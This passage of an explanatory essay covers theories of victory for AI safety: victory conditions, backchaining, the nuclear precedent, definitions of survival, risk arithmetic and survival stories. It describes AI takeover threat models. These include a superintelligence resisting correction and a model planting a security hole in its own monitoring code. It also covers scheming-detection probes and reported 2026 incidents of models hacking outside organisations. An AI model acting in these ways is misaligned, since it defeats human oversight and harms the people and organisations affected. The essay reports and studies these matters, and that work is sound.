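# What would count as success in AI safety, and how strategy depends on the answer

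## What is a theory of change for AI safety, and why state a victory condition?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Some people in the field study how AI models work internally, while others draft laws, protect data centres from theft, or try to get rival governments to talk. A theory of change is an account of how present actions like these lead, step by step, to a desired outcome. Charities and their funders have used the term for decades to explain how, say, a school meals programme would eventually raise adult incomes. The idea is harder to apply in AI safety because people in the field disagree about the outcome they want as well as the steps. Some would count it as success if nobody ever built AI far more capable than people. Others think somebody will build it regardless, and that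 success means being able to trust it.

### Why some researchers fear for human survival

The fear of losing control to AI is older than the AI industry. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and within ten years the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that people would be unable to stop them. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces the present debate back to both men.

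The usual argument today is that developers cannot simply read off which goals a model has learned, because they train it by rewarding good results over a vast number of attempts rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. An AI is aligned if its goals do not lead it to act against the people it should serve, and nobody yet has a reliable test for this. The problem matters less while systems are weak, since people can notice bad behaviour and correct it. A superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, could anticipate the correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that nobody can switch off, so a misaligned superintelligence would have a reason to resist correction, and probably the means. The result would be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and people would have no second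 chance to prevent it. A simpler fear is that a hostile state or a small group will use AI to cause harm, for example by engineering a pandemic.

One can dispute every step of this argument (a badly trained system might just be useless), but the events of 2026 have made the danger harder to treat as remote. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. ABC News noted that people had switched off some of the guardrails in these cases. By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just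 solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

An Anthropic safety researcher put the risk of AI killing all humans in the next ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, gave no number but spoke of "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. These are personal judgements, because nobody has data on how often civilisations survive superintelligence.

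### Four terms, applied to one kind of research

A threat model describes how a catastrophe would come about. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five pathways, according to who intends the deaths: states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself, or nobody.

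A victory condition is a state of the world that, once reached, counts as having survived advanced AI. A theory of victory combines a victory condition with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Usage varies a little. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, for instance, emphasizes the strategy, defining a theory of victory as the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good outcomes.

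Interpretability research illustrates the difference between these terms. Researchers in this field try to work out, from the numbers inside a neural network, why the network behaves as it does. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind describes a threat model in which an advanced model inserts a security hole into the code that monitors it, and nobody can tell whether the model was scheming or just confused. The theory of change is roughly that researchers build probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and take very little compute to run, and a company attaches them to its deployed models. When a probe flags something, investigators examine the model's internals to find out what caused the action. The company then raises the alarm if the model was scheming, or fixes an ordinary bug if it was confused.

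Every step in that chain could succeed and the world could still end up in trouble, because the chain doesn't specify when humanity is safe. A victory condition has to specify that. One candidate is a world in which developers can check the goals of any system strong enough to take over, and nobody runs a system that fails the check. A theory of victory adds how that world comes about: the tools for checking goals mature before the dangerous systems arrive, the leading companies act on unwelcome results, and someone stops the developers who refuse to check.

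The choice of victory condition also changes how good the research has to be, so the same probes may be nearly sufficient for one condition but far from sufficient for another. The Google DeepMind team says its work should interest even people who want AI development to pause, because rigorous evidence of a scheming model would help others respond properly to a warning. A single well-documented case might be enough for that purpose. A world that relies on checking every powerful system needs much stronger evidence, because it needs grounds for believing that a given model has no dangerous goals at all. The team has set that goal aside and aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", because it judges interpretability to be good at providing qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise.

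### Reasoning back from the end

Backchaining means starting from the end state and asking what would have to be true just before it, then before that, until you reach something a person can do now. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, describes his version in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He asks what it would take for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual work) to go well, picks an intermediate goal, and looks for a task on today's models that can serve as a proxy for that goal.

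His example of an intermediate goal is to make models believe that they are not being tested. Before developers can trust a powerful model, they need to know how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and a test cannot show them this if the model recognises the test. They therefore need a way to suppress that recognition. One candidate is a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from a concept. Some current models notice when they are being tested, so researchers can try steering vectors on them now and measure whether their behaviour changes.

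A team can also reason forwards, from the problems at hand. Anthropic's interpretability team used to seek a complete account of how neural networks work, but over the past year it has moved to research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains the change mostly by pressing needs: models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and real incidents need forensic investigation. Google DeepMind's team talks much more about working backwards, yet it has ended up with a rather similar list of projects. Over short horizons, then, the direction of reasoning may matter less than advocates of working backwards think.

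A stronger objection came from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the essay in which the DeepMind team explained its change of course. The commenter argued that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change for the most important breakthroughs beforehand. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. The team partly agrees, since it leaves room for exploratory projects with only one somewhat plausible story of how they might help. The objection seems right about individual projects, but it is less persuasive about a whole field, particularly one whose members, unlike Newton, think they have a deadline.

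### The case for naming a victory condition

In 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock made the fullest case for working backward from the desired outcome, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. They observed that people in AI governance mostly describe their aim negatively, as a set of threats to prevent. They proposed describing it positively, as existential security, which is roughly a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is negligible, either permanently or for long enough to plan the future carefully. They call a victory condition an "endgame", a term they borrow from chess.

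They expect two benefits. The first is clarity, because it is generally easier to work out how to bring about one particular outcome than how to avoid several. For example, beginners at chess lose to a handful of opening traps. They can learn to avoid each trap, but it is often easier to learn one opening system, a fixed arrangement of pieces that works passably against most replies.

The analogy makes the proposal look somewhat stronger than it is. Chess players trust an opening system because people have played it thousands of times, but nobody has been through the development of very capable AI even once. A victory condition must also rule out all five of Critch and Tsimerman's pathways, so each danger becomes a requirement on the target. But having a target does help people notice gaps. Someone who only works down a list of dangers can finish it without asking what a world full of very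 capable, well-behaved AI systems would look like, or whether people would be safe in it.

The other benefit is coherence, for which the case is stronger. Groups that never state their aims may undermine one another without knowing it. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine high-level views of how the world might get through the transition to powerful AI, and ask which policies each view favours. Widening the American lead over China looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. An organisation lobbying for a bigger lead and one building trust between Washington and Beijing might both describe their work as reducing AI risk and draw on the same donors, yet undo each other's work. By contrast, better cybersecurity at AI developers looks desirable in almost all nine visions, so people who hold different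 visions can work on it together.

There is some sign that people in the field saw the lack of clear victory conditions as a problem. Rethink Priorities surveyed people with knowledge of AI governance in late 2022 because limited strategic clarity seemed to be a key bottleneck. It sent the survey to 229 people and received 107 replies. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an earlier post in Convergence's series, likewise found much less work on theories of victory than on threat models.

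Katzke and Bullock also give tests for a strategy:

- It should be plausible. A strategy of persuading every major AI company to stop at once, voluntarily, fails.
- It should be prescriptive, in the sense of telling people what to do. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier that halts AI for good might come true, but it gives nobody anything to work on.
- It should be robust across scenarios. A scenario here is a combination of big unknowns, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives, how suddenly, and how hard alignment is.

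The literature review *Advanced AI governance* calls these unknowns "strategic parameters." Its examples include who is likely to build advanced AI and when governments can effectively intervene.

The more scenarios a theory of victory has to cover, the less clear a target it provides. Since no single strategy is likely to work in every scenario, Katzke and Bullock expect a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditionals that prescribe different endgames, and the means of reaching them, for different scenarios. That is sensible, but it gives planners several targets instead of one, and they must also find out which scenario they are in. Katzke and Bullock recognise this difficulty. They suggest that people without a clearly preferable theory of victory should favour measures that support several theories, and commit fully to one only if few such measures exist.

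### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, would start and more or less finish with measures of that kind. A plan, as he uses the word, suits an undertaking that fails by default and succeeds only if several unlikely things all happen, such as founding a company. He doubts that AI risk is like this. He thinks humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the effort to prevent it barely grows, and so he prefers a playbook, a set of plays that each improve the odds. His four are alignment research, standards and monitoring for AI companies, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. In most of these, he argues, a little success helps a little, and a big success could put the world in a very good position even if the other plays go badly. (He makes an exception for security, where he finds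 the big win far-fetched.)

How much a plan helps depends on the starting odds. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent and each of four measures independently removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. One measure alone brings the risk down to 45 percent, and all four bring it to about 33 percent. Now suppose instead that survival requires four independent achievements, each with a 10 percent chance. The chance of survival is then 1 in 10,000, and doubling the chance of one achievement raises it only to 2 in 10,000. A playbook is enough in the first case, but in the second, people need to know how the pieces fit together before any piece is worth much. Karnofsky acknowledges that many people think the starting odds are so bad that only something like a plan offers hope, though he says he mostly cannot see where their confidence comes from.

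Karnofsky's playbook does assume a rough victory condition, though: someone builds safe AI of about human level, and careful developers then use it to outnumber and restrain the careless ones. At least one of his plays, building a successful and careful AI company, depends on this picture. If survival instead means that nobody builds superintelligence, such a company may well be part of the problem. Karnofsky rates this play the trickiest of the four, with the highest downside, and discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic.

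Another reason not to state a victory condition is that success stories are easy to criticize. Almost everyone can agree that a stolen or rogue model would be bad, but a detailed account of how things go well has to specify who ends up with power and what sort of life is worth having, and readers will object to both. Some early proposals had one group secretly disabling everyone else's AI chips, and such talk probably put off many potential allies. Detail also gives critics more to dispute. Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketched six ways the arrival of transformative AI could go well, and raised their own doubts about each one. LawAI suggests avoiding the problem by concentrating on keeping democratic governments able to make good decisions later.

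None of this is a strong reason to leave the aim unexamined. Katzke and Bullock ask people to make their theories of victory explicit, but public only "when appropriate", so a group can write down its aim, test it and show it to allies without publishing it. Karnofsky had earlier complained of a "big vacuum" where there should be well-thought-through visions of a good transition, in a passage that Hobbhahn and colleagues quote. He thought developing such visions would be worth billions of dollars.

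### The nuclear precedent

People have tried to name a victory condition for a dangerous technology before. Convergence Analysis draws on the years just after 1945, when only the United States could make atomic bombs and prominent scientists and thinkers argued in public about how the danger might end.

Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had nearly the same victory condition for nuclear weapons but very different strategies. Shortly after Hiroshima, Russell proposed an international authority with the sole power to make the new bombs, armed forces to match, and control of all uranium. He wanted the United States to use its temporary superiority to insist on disarmament everywhere except at home and among its close allies, arguing that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected coercion. He argued that even a victorious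 preventive war would take a ground invasion of Europe, leave the western half of the continent in ruins, and commit the victors to policing the Soviet Union for generations. He preferred to offer federation and wait for the Soviet bloc to accept. Edward Teller, later known as the "father of the hydrogen bomb", also argued at one point for world government, with or without Russia at the start.

Neither strategy was carried out. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, ending the four-year American monopoly that Russell's strategy depended on, and no world government formed. Instead, the two sides settled into deterrence, in which each holds back because the other could destroy it in return. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although Einstein had thought that a world of nuclear-armed states led inevitably to war.

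This history gives some support to sceptics of grand theories of victory. The famous proposals were never carried out, yet the world has avoided nuclear war for eighty years, and a confident prediction of doom has so far failed. But eighty years is not very long, and even if the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year (an illustrative figure), there would be about a 45 percent chance of avoiding it for that long. Katzke and Bullock do not count deterrence as existential security, because it works only as long as the leaders of nuclear states behave more or less rationally.

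The precedent also fits AI imperfectly, and most of the differences are discouraging. Bombs need uranium and large plants that satellites and inspectors can often find, whereas a thief can copy a trained AI model, so a monopoly like the one Russell wanted to exploit might not last even four years. AI also has enormous peaceful uses, so abstaining from it would mean giving up more. The main encouraging difference is that AI, unlike a bomb, could also strengthen defences. The physicists of the Manhattan Project worried only briefly about losing control of the weapon itself, when they considered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. A government that wins a race to superintelligence may be unable to control what it has built, and therefore unable to use it to deter a rival.

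## What counts as having survived?

The same future can be a success by one definition of survival and a catastrophe by another, because definitions differ in how much humanity may lose and how long its safety must last. Some writers also consider whether anyone gets the benefits superintelligence could provide. Convergence Analysis defines security strictly enough that nuclear deterrence falls short of it. Other writers have a lower standard for AI, and would say humanity has survived as long as people are alive and reasonably free.

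### Four grades of loss

The least demanding standard is that some people remain alive, but few writers stop there. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate four losses:

- Extinction ends human life completely.
- Near-extinction cuts the human population drastically for thousands of years.
- Loss of autonomy means that AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny.
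- Loss of political control means that AI systems govern humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

They count extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy as failures to survive, but not the loss of political control alone. Humanity survives, in their sense, if AIs run the world government and otherwise let people flourish. It also survives if AIs seize the Earth and let people live, with restrictions, in "a kind of wildlife refuge". The definition is stricter about time, since humanity must survive for a few thousand years.

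Losing autonomy is easy to confuse with losing political control. People under an AI government might choose their work, friends and religion while having no say in any decision that affects everyone. Cappelen and his co-authors must be using "autonomy" to mean control over one's own life, rather than over humanity's future, since otherwise every loss of political control would also be a loss of autonomy.

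In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Kate Vredenburgh (2025) objects that the list leaves out wellbeing. AIs might compete with people for resources until the average human life was unacceptably poor, without killing anyone or dictating anyone's choices. She would put that outcome in the same category as extinction.

In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition omits this case, and say that different definitions suit different purposes. But they doubt that including it would much change the overall estimate of risk. If humans and AIs coexist peacefully, or humans control the AIs, they find it hard to see why people would live badly for long. If AIs control humans and want their resources, they expect the AIs to push people below subsistence for the same reason they would push them down to it, so that people die out.

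That argument works for AIs that are completely indifferent to people. It is weaker for AIs that care about people slightly, which might set aside just enough resources to keep them alive. It also treats humans as one party, though a small group could control the AIs and live very well while everyone else lived badly.

### Why a small risk may not be small enough

A world can avoid all of these losses today and still run a high risk of suffering one tomorrow. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a dystopia without escape. His goal is existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Michael Aird's *What is existential security?* (2020) examines what it would take for the risk to stay low.

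Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent every year. The chance of avoiding it for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the risk over the century is about 63 percent. Catastrophe arrives after 100 years on average, and over a long enough period it is practically certain. A lower constant rate only postpones it. Ord's own example is a risk of 1 percent per century, which would give humanity another 10,000 years on average, or about 5 percent of the time it has already existed.

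Now suppose the risk starts at 1 percent a year but falls by 5 percent each year, to 0.95 percent, then 0.9025 percent, and so on. These yearly risks add up to a finite sum, 0.01 ÷ 0.05 = 0.20. Multiplying the yearly chances of survival gives about an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely, so the total risk over all time is about 18 percent. Roughly two thirds of that risk comes in the first twenty years, and almost none is left after a century.

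This is why Ord asks for a risk that keeps falling. He compares total risk to a budget that humanity can spend only once and must share among all future generations. He also thinks a steady decline may be easier than it sounds, because one effort can lower the risk in many later periods. For example, a good institution for managing new dangers keeps working after its founders have gone. The world may also eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, think the risk from AI tends to grow unless safety research keeps up, because older safety methods may stop working as systems become more capable.

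Aird replies to Ord that a constant risk would also be enough if it were low enough. If the last stars die in a trillion years, and the risk stays at 1 in 100 trillion a year until then, the total risk is only about 1 percent. Aird is right, and over shorter periods the yearly risk doesn't need to be nearly so low. A falling risk is enough only if it falls fast enough for the yearly risks to have a finite sum. The table compares four illustrative cases.

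| Yearly risk | Total over 100 years | Total over 3,000 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent, constant | 63% | almost 100% | 100% |
| 1 percent, falling each year by 5 percent of itself | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1 percent in year one, 1/2 percent in year two, 1/3 percent in year three, and so on | 5% | 8% | 100% |
| 1 in 60,000, constant | 0.2% | 5% | 100% |

Only the risk that falls by 5 percent each year leaves any chance of surviving forever. But over 3,000 years, about the period Cappelen and his co-authors have in mind, it gives a much worse chance of survival than a constant risk of 1 in 60,000 a year. Someone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years should therefore worry less about whether the risk keeps falling forever and more about how high it is at the start.

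Either way, it would be hard to know that the world had reached the target. If the yearly risk is constant, people would need about 180,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident, from that record alone, that the risk is below 1 in 60,000 per year. Any earlier confidence has to come from understanding how the danger works and why the safeguards hold.

### Does AI risk build up over time?

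Compounding yearly risks makes sense if the world faces the same danger year after year. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* calls this a state risk and gives asteroid strikes as an example. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. After that event, the total risk would probably stop rising, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent later ones.

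If AI is mostly a step risk, a world that gets through the transition has largely survived, so the chance of getting through it matters most. Delay then gives alignment research more time, but it also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. If each more capable generation of AI is a new step, the risks accumulate much as yearly risks do. Cappelen and his co-authors expect something like this, because they think developers who make one generation safe will go on to build a more powerful one.

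There might also be no identifiable moment of danger. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, from accumulative ones, in which AI gradually weakens the systems people depend on until a shock brings them down. Vredenburgh compares accumulative risk to banking before a financial crisis. Banks held less and less cash in reserve, but a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the whole system became fragile without the small failures that might have prompted stricter rules.

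She points out that such risks are hard to forbid. Each new use of AI adds very little danger and often brings a clear benefit, so a regulator who judges one use at a time will approve nearly all of them, even if together they are unacceptable. Ord's budget would help, since the regulator could count the risk from each use against a fixed total. But someone would have to set the total and estimate the risk from each use, and for AI nobody can yet do either with much precision.

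### Two tests for an end state

Convergence Analysis proposes two tests for existential security. An end state should have an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years, and it should keep humanity's options open.

The range in the time test is wide. If the yearly risk is constant, an expected time to failure of 500 years means a 0.2 percent risk each year and an 18 percent chance of catastrophe in the first century. That is slightly worse than one turn of Russian roulette, and hard to reconcile with Convergence's own requirement that the risk be negligible. At 5,000 years, the chance in the first century is about 2 percent, which could arguably count as negligible.

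The options test rules out futures that are safe but can't be changed. Convergence does not want people to lock in a dystopia, or even a mediocre world, just because it is secure. It prefers a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what relationship with AI it wants. Security makes such a period possible, but Convergence does not equate it with human flourishing.

A moratorium, meaning an enforced halt to AI development beyond a set threshold, does well on this test, because people can lift it later and can use weaker AI in the meantime. An AI Leviathan does worse. This is Convergence's term for a well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that has the power to enforce safety on everyone. If its builders made a mistake, people might be unable to correct it. The builders could leave people some means of controlling the Leviathan, but malicious or unwise people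 might then use those means to weaken the enforcement.

The same difficulty affects any end state, because people who can change course can also change it for the worse. A government that can lift a moratorium, for example, can lift it too soon. There may be no world that fully passes both tests, so people who want existential security have to decide how far they would compromise on one to do better on the other.

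### Victory and costly non-failure

The definitions so far barely cover what people gain from AI. Joe Carlsmith's definition, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, includes these gains by setting two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety means avoiding a scenario in which AI systems gain power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet. He calls this scenario "loss of control", but it is close to what others call an AI takeover, and narrower than the loss of political control described above. Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligence could do for people if it tried and they let it, such as curing diseases.

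An outcome that achieves both Safety and Benefits is a victory. One that achieves only Safety is a costly non-failure, because people have avoided the disaster but given up much of what made the technology attractive. Carlsmith aims for victory and would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

Refusing to build superintelligent agents does not necessarily mean giving up their benefits. Carlsmith mentions alternatives such as AI that does not act as an agent, AI with narrow abilities, and enhanced human thinking, including detailed computer emulations of human brains. These routes might be slower or more expensive. But if, for example, curing a disease depends mainly on long clinical trials, a fast system slightly better than human researchers might deliver the cure almost as soon as a superintelligence would.

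Giving up the benefits can also make safety harder to keep. Carlsmith cares most about benefits that would aid the transition itself, such as superintelligent help in making the next generation of AI safe or in getting rival governments to coordinate. He remarks that, in a sense, the world already has Safety without Benefits, and that the threat remains. Costly non-failure may therefore not last long.

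Carlsmith's definition of victory does not require permanent safety, or even safety for a few decades. It could be met if one developer gained safe access to superintelligence while a careless rival was about to lose control of its own. He leaves permanence out partly to keep his subject manageable, and partly because trying to secure the future forever seems to him too controlling. He would rather put people a few years from now in a position to get safe, superintelligent help with their own problems. Ord and Carlsmith may disagree less than this suggests, because Ord also relies on later generations to keep lowering the risk. But Ord would not call humanity secure until it was on that path, and Carlsmith's victory can come well before then.

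His definition of Safety also covers less than survival. It concerns only AI that acts against its makers' intentions, and he treats misuse as a separate problem. If a doomsday cult built an AI to kill everyone and it succeeded, this would not be a loss of control in his sense, because the AI would have done what its designers intended.

These definitions mostly leave out the AIs themselves. Carlsmith thinks AIs may well be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter for their own sake. If so, a world that met every definition here could still depend on forced labour by AIs, and he worries that his own work on controlling AI might help bring that about.

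### Four hard cases

The differences matter most in futures that some people would count as survival and others would not. The table's autonomy column follows Cappelen et al., the next two columns follow Convergence, and the last two follow Carlsmith.

| Future | People survive with autonomy | Very long time to failure | Options open | No AI takeover | Access to benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
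| Permanent, benevolent AI government | Yes | If it stays benevolent | No | Only if people gave it power freely | Unclear |
| Lasting human dictatorship | Disputed | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes |
| People safe with a sliver of the future's resources | Yes | If the AIs' goodwill lasts | No | Depends how the AIs got the rest | On a small scale |
| Superintelligence forgone for ever | Yes | While enforcement holds | Only if people can lift the halt | Yes | Only by other routes |

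#### A benevolent AI government

Carlsmith's verdict depends on how the AIs gained power. If people handed it over voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion, there was no loss of control, although he adds that the result could still be bad. If the AIs seized power, Safety failed. Two worlds could therefore look identical to their inhabitants even though only one would count as a failure.

How a government came to power is some evidence of how it will behave, so the distinction matters, but whether people can remove the government probably matters more to those who live under it. If they can't, their safety depends on it staying benevolent for thousands of years, through every change it makes to itself. It is also doubtful that such a case would meet the Benefits condition, because Carlsmith requires that some people be able to use the AI's work if they choose, and an AI government might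 reserve that choice for itself.

#### A human dictatorship

Suppose a ruler gains superintelligence first and uses it to hold power permanently. This is a victory under Carlsmith's definitions, because no AI has gone rogue and some humans have access to the benefits of superintelligence. He acknowledges, without endorsing such a regime, that this benefits condition is compatible with a totalitarian regime that uses superintelligence mainly in bad ways. A "victory" in his sense therefore guarantees little for most people.

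Suppose a dictator depends on AI surveillance to stop people making meaningful choices. Cappelen and his co-authors define loss of autonomy as something that happens when AI systems become dominant. Under a literal reading of that definition, humanity has survived, because the dominant party is a person. Rory Svarc's *Defending Alignment* restates the definition so that AI destroys humanity if extremely powerful systems are causally responsible, in some non-trivial way, for extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy. The dictatorship would probably meet that condition, so humanity would not count as having survived.

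Ord's definition gives the clearest answer, which is that an unrecoverable dystopia destroys humanity's potential no matter who runs it, and is worse if their rule is long and stable. Convergence's options test leads to the same conclusion.

#### A sliver of the future

Humans might lose control of nearly everything and still live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a likely result if current AI development soon leads to AGI. AIs that care even slightly about human welfare might support humanity, because doing so would take a very small share of the matter and computing power they could eventually use. People might then live as well as that share allows, while AIs take the rest of the reachable universe.

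Cappelen and his co-authors would call that survival, but it may well be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, because humanity has permanently lost most of what it could have achieved. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly expects takeovers that leave people alive to make the future much less good.

The answer depends mainly on how value grows with resources. If a thousand times the resources allow a thousand times as many good lives, and each life adds the same value, keeping a tiny share of the resources is almost as bad as keeping none. If what matters most is that people alive today and their descendants live freely and well, one solar system may be enough. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a world with many AIs, only some of them aligned, and note that a risk-averse person would prefer a guaranteed share of the resources to an equal chance of getting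 them all. For example, such a person would prefer a guaranteed half to a coin toss for everything. This reasoning concerns sizeable shares, so it does not show that a billionth is nearly as good as a half. It also assumes that the AIs keep an agreement to share.

#### A permanent halt

Humanity could avoid the danger by never building superintelligence. Cappelen and his co-authors count a lasting ban as one of the main ways to survive. Carlsmith considers never building it a costly non-failure, unless people obtain the main benefits some other way. By Convergence's options test, a permanent halt keeps humanity's options open if each generation could lift it but chooses not to. If nobody could ever lift the halt, it would lock humanity into one future, even if that future were comfortable.

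The halt also does nothing directly about other dangers. Convergence Analysis says that advanced AI might help protect people against nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change, and so would prefer the faster of two equally safe approaches to getting those benefits. Whether a permanent halt is safer overall therefore depends on how large those other risks are and how well weaker AI can reduce them.

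### How the definition moves the probability

Cappelen and his co-authors point out that the more strictly "doom" is defined, the lower its probability. They invite readers who care about a broader kind of disaster, in which AI kills millions of people or more, to replace "P(doom)" with "P(gloom)".

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces the chances Paul Christiano gave for several outcomes in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent. He gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that time. One could accurately report his view as 20 percent or 46 percent, depending on which outcome is meant.

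The figures overlap. Of the 20 points for mass death, 11 come from takeover and 9 from war, terrorism and similar causes. Takeover has 22 points in total, so most people survive in about half of the takeovers he imagined. Adding the 9 points to the 22 gives 31, which leaves 15 of the 46 points for futures that humanity ruins in some other way, such as a permanent dictatorship.

A risk estimate can depend more on which outcome is being forecast than on who makes the forecast. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses results from a forecasting tournament on risks from all causes by 2100. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave a 9 percent chance of a global catastrophe and a 1 percent chance of extinction. Experts gave 20 percent and 6 percent. The experts' figure for catastrophe was about twice the superforecasters' figure,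 but the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe was nine times their figure for extinction.

Comparing headline numbers can therefore mislead readers about who is more pessimistic. The Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10 percent was only for extinction in the next ten years. Christiano's 46 percent covered a much broader set of outcomes, within ten years of powerful AI being built.

Some of these distinctions should affect what people do, and others probably should not. Redwood Research argues that, on typical views, it makes little practical difference whether one expects a takeover to kill 25 percent of people or 90 percent, since either figure is a strong reason to prevent takeovers. But the other ruined futures to which Christiano assigns 15 points should affect what people do, because making AI obey its developers could greatly reduce the risk of takeover and do nothing to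 stop one of those developers from becoming a dictator.

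## Must everything go right, or is one success enough?

People who agree on what counts as survival can still disagree about how much has to go well to achieve it. An account of survival is disjunctive if any one of several achievements would be enough, such as a lasting ban on superintelligence, and conjunctive if several achievements are all necessary, so that failing at any one means failing overall. If four achievements each have an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94 percent, while the chance that all four succeed is about 6 percent.

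### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues give a disjunctive account. They begin with an argument for doom that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one premise is false. A survival story is one way for that to happen, and there are two for each premise:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
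- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

According to the paper, each story faces a difficulty. AI keeps attracting money and talent, no competitor can stop the race alone, people and AIs may want the same resources, and no safeguard is perfectly reliable. Critics think some of these difficulties are overstated. Svarc, for example, argues that the paper fails to show that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with people at all.

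The paper treats the stories as layers of Swiss cheese, a picture that comes from accident research. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The chance of doom is therefore the chance that every layer fails:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

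The word "given" matters here. Suppose two shipping companies might each send a boat for a castaway. The castaway can board only one, so the second company's contribution depends on how likely it is to come if the first doesn't. Likewise, a ban's contribution to survival is the chance that it works in worlds where the science does not stall by itself.

Cappelen and colleagues then work through some sample views. Each story's percentage is its chance of success if the stories to its left have failed.

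| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the person who puts most hope in alignment, for example, the risk of doom is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. Because the probabilities are multiplied, moderate disagreements about each story become very large disagreements about the overall risk. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and the pessimist's estimate of the risk of doom is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's.

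Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent. Someone who is 80 percent confident of either kind of plateau still has to be 75 percent confident in alignment or oversight to keep the probability of doom down to 5 percent. They think the difficulties they raise make the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable.

Any risk estimate as low as 0.01 percent is also suspect because the argument behind it may be flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the chance of such a flaw can be much larger than the estimate itself. Suppose the optimist's reasoning has a 1 percent chance of being badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 10 percent. That possibility alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, ten times the original estimate.

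### The same sum from the other side

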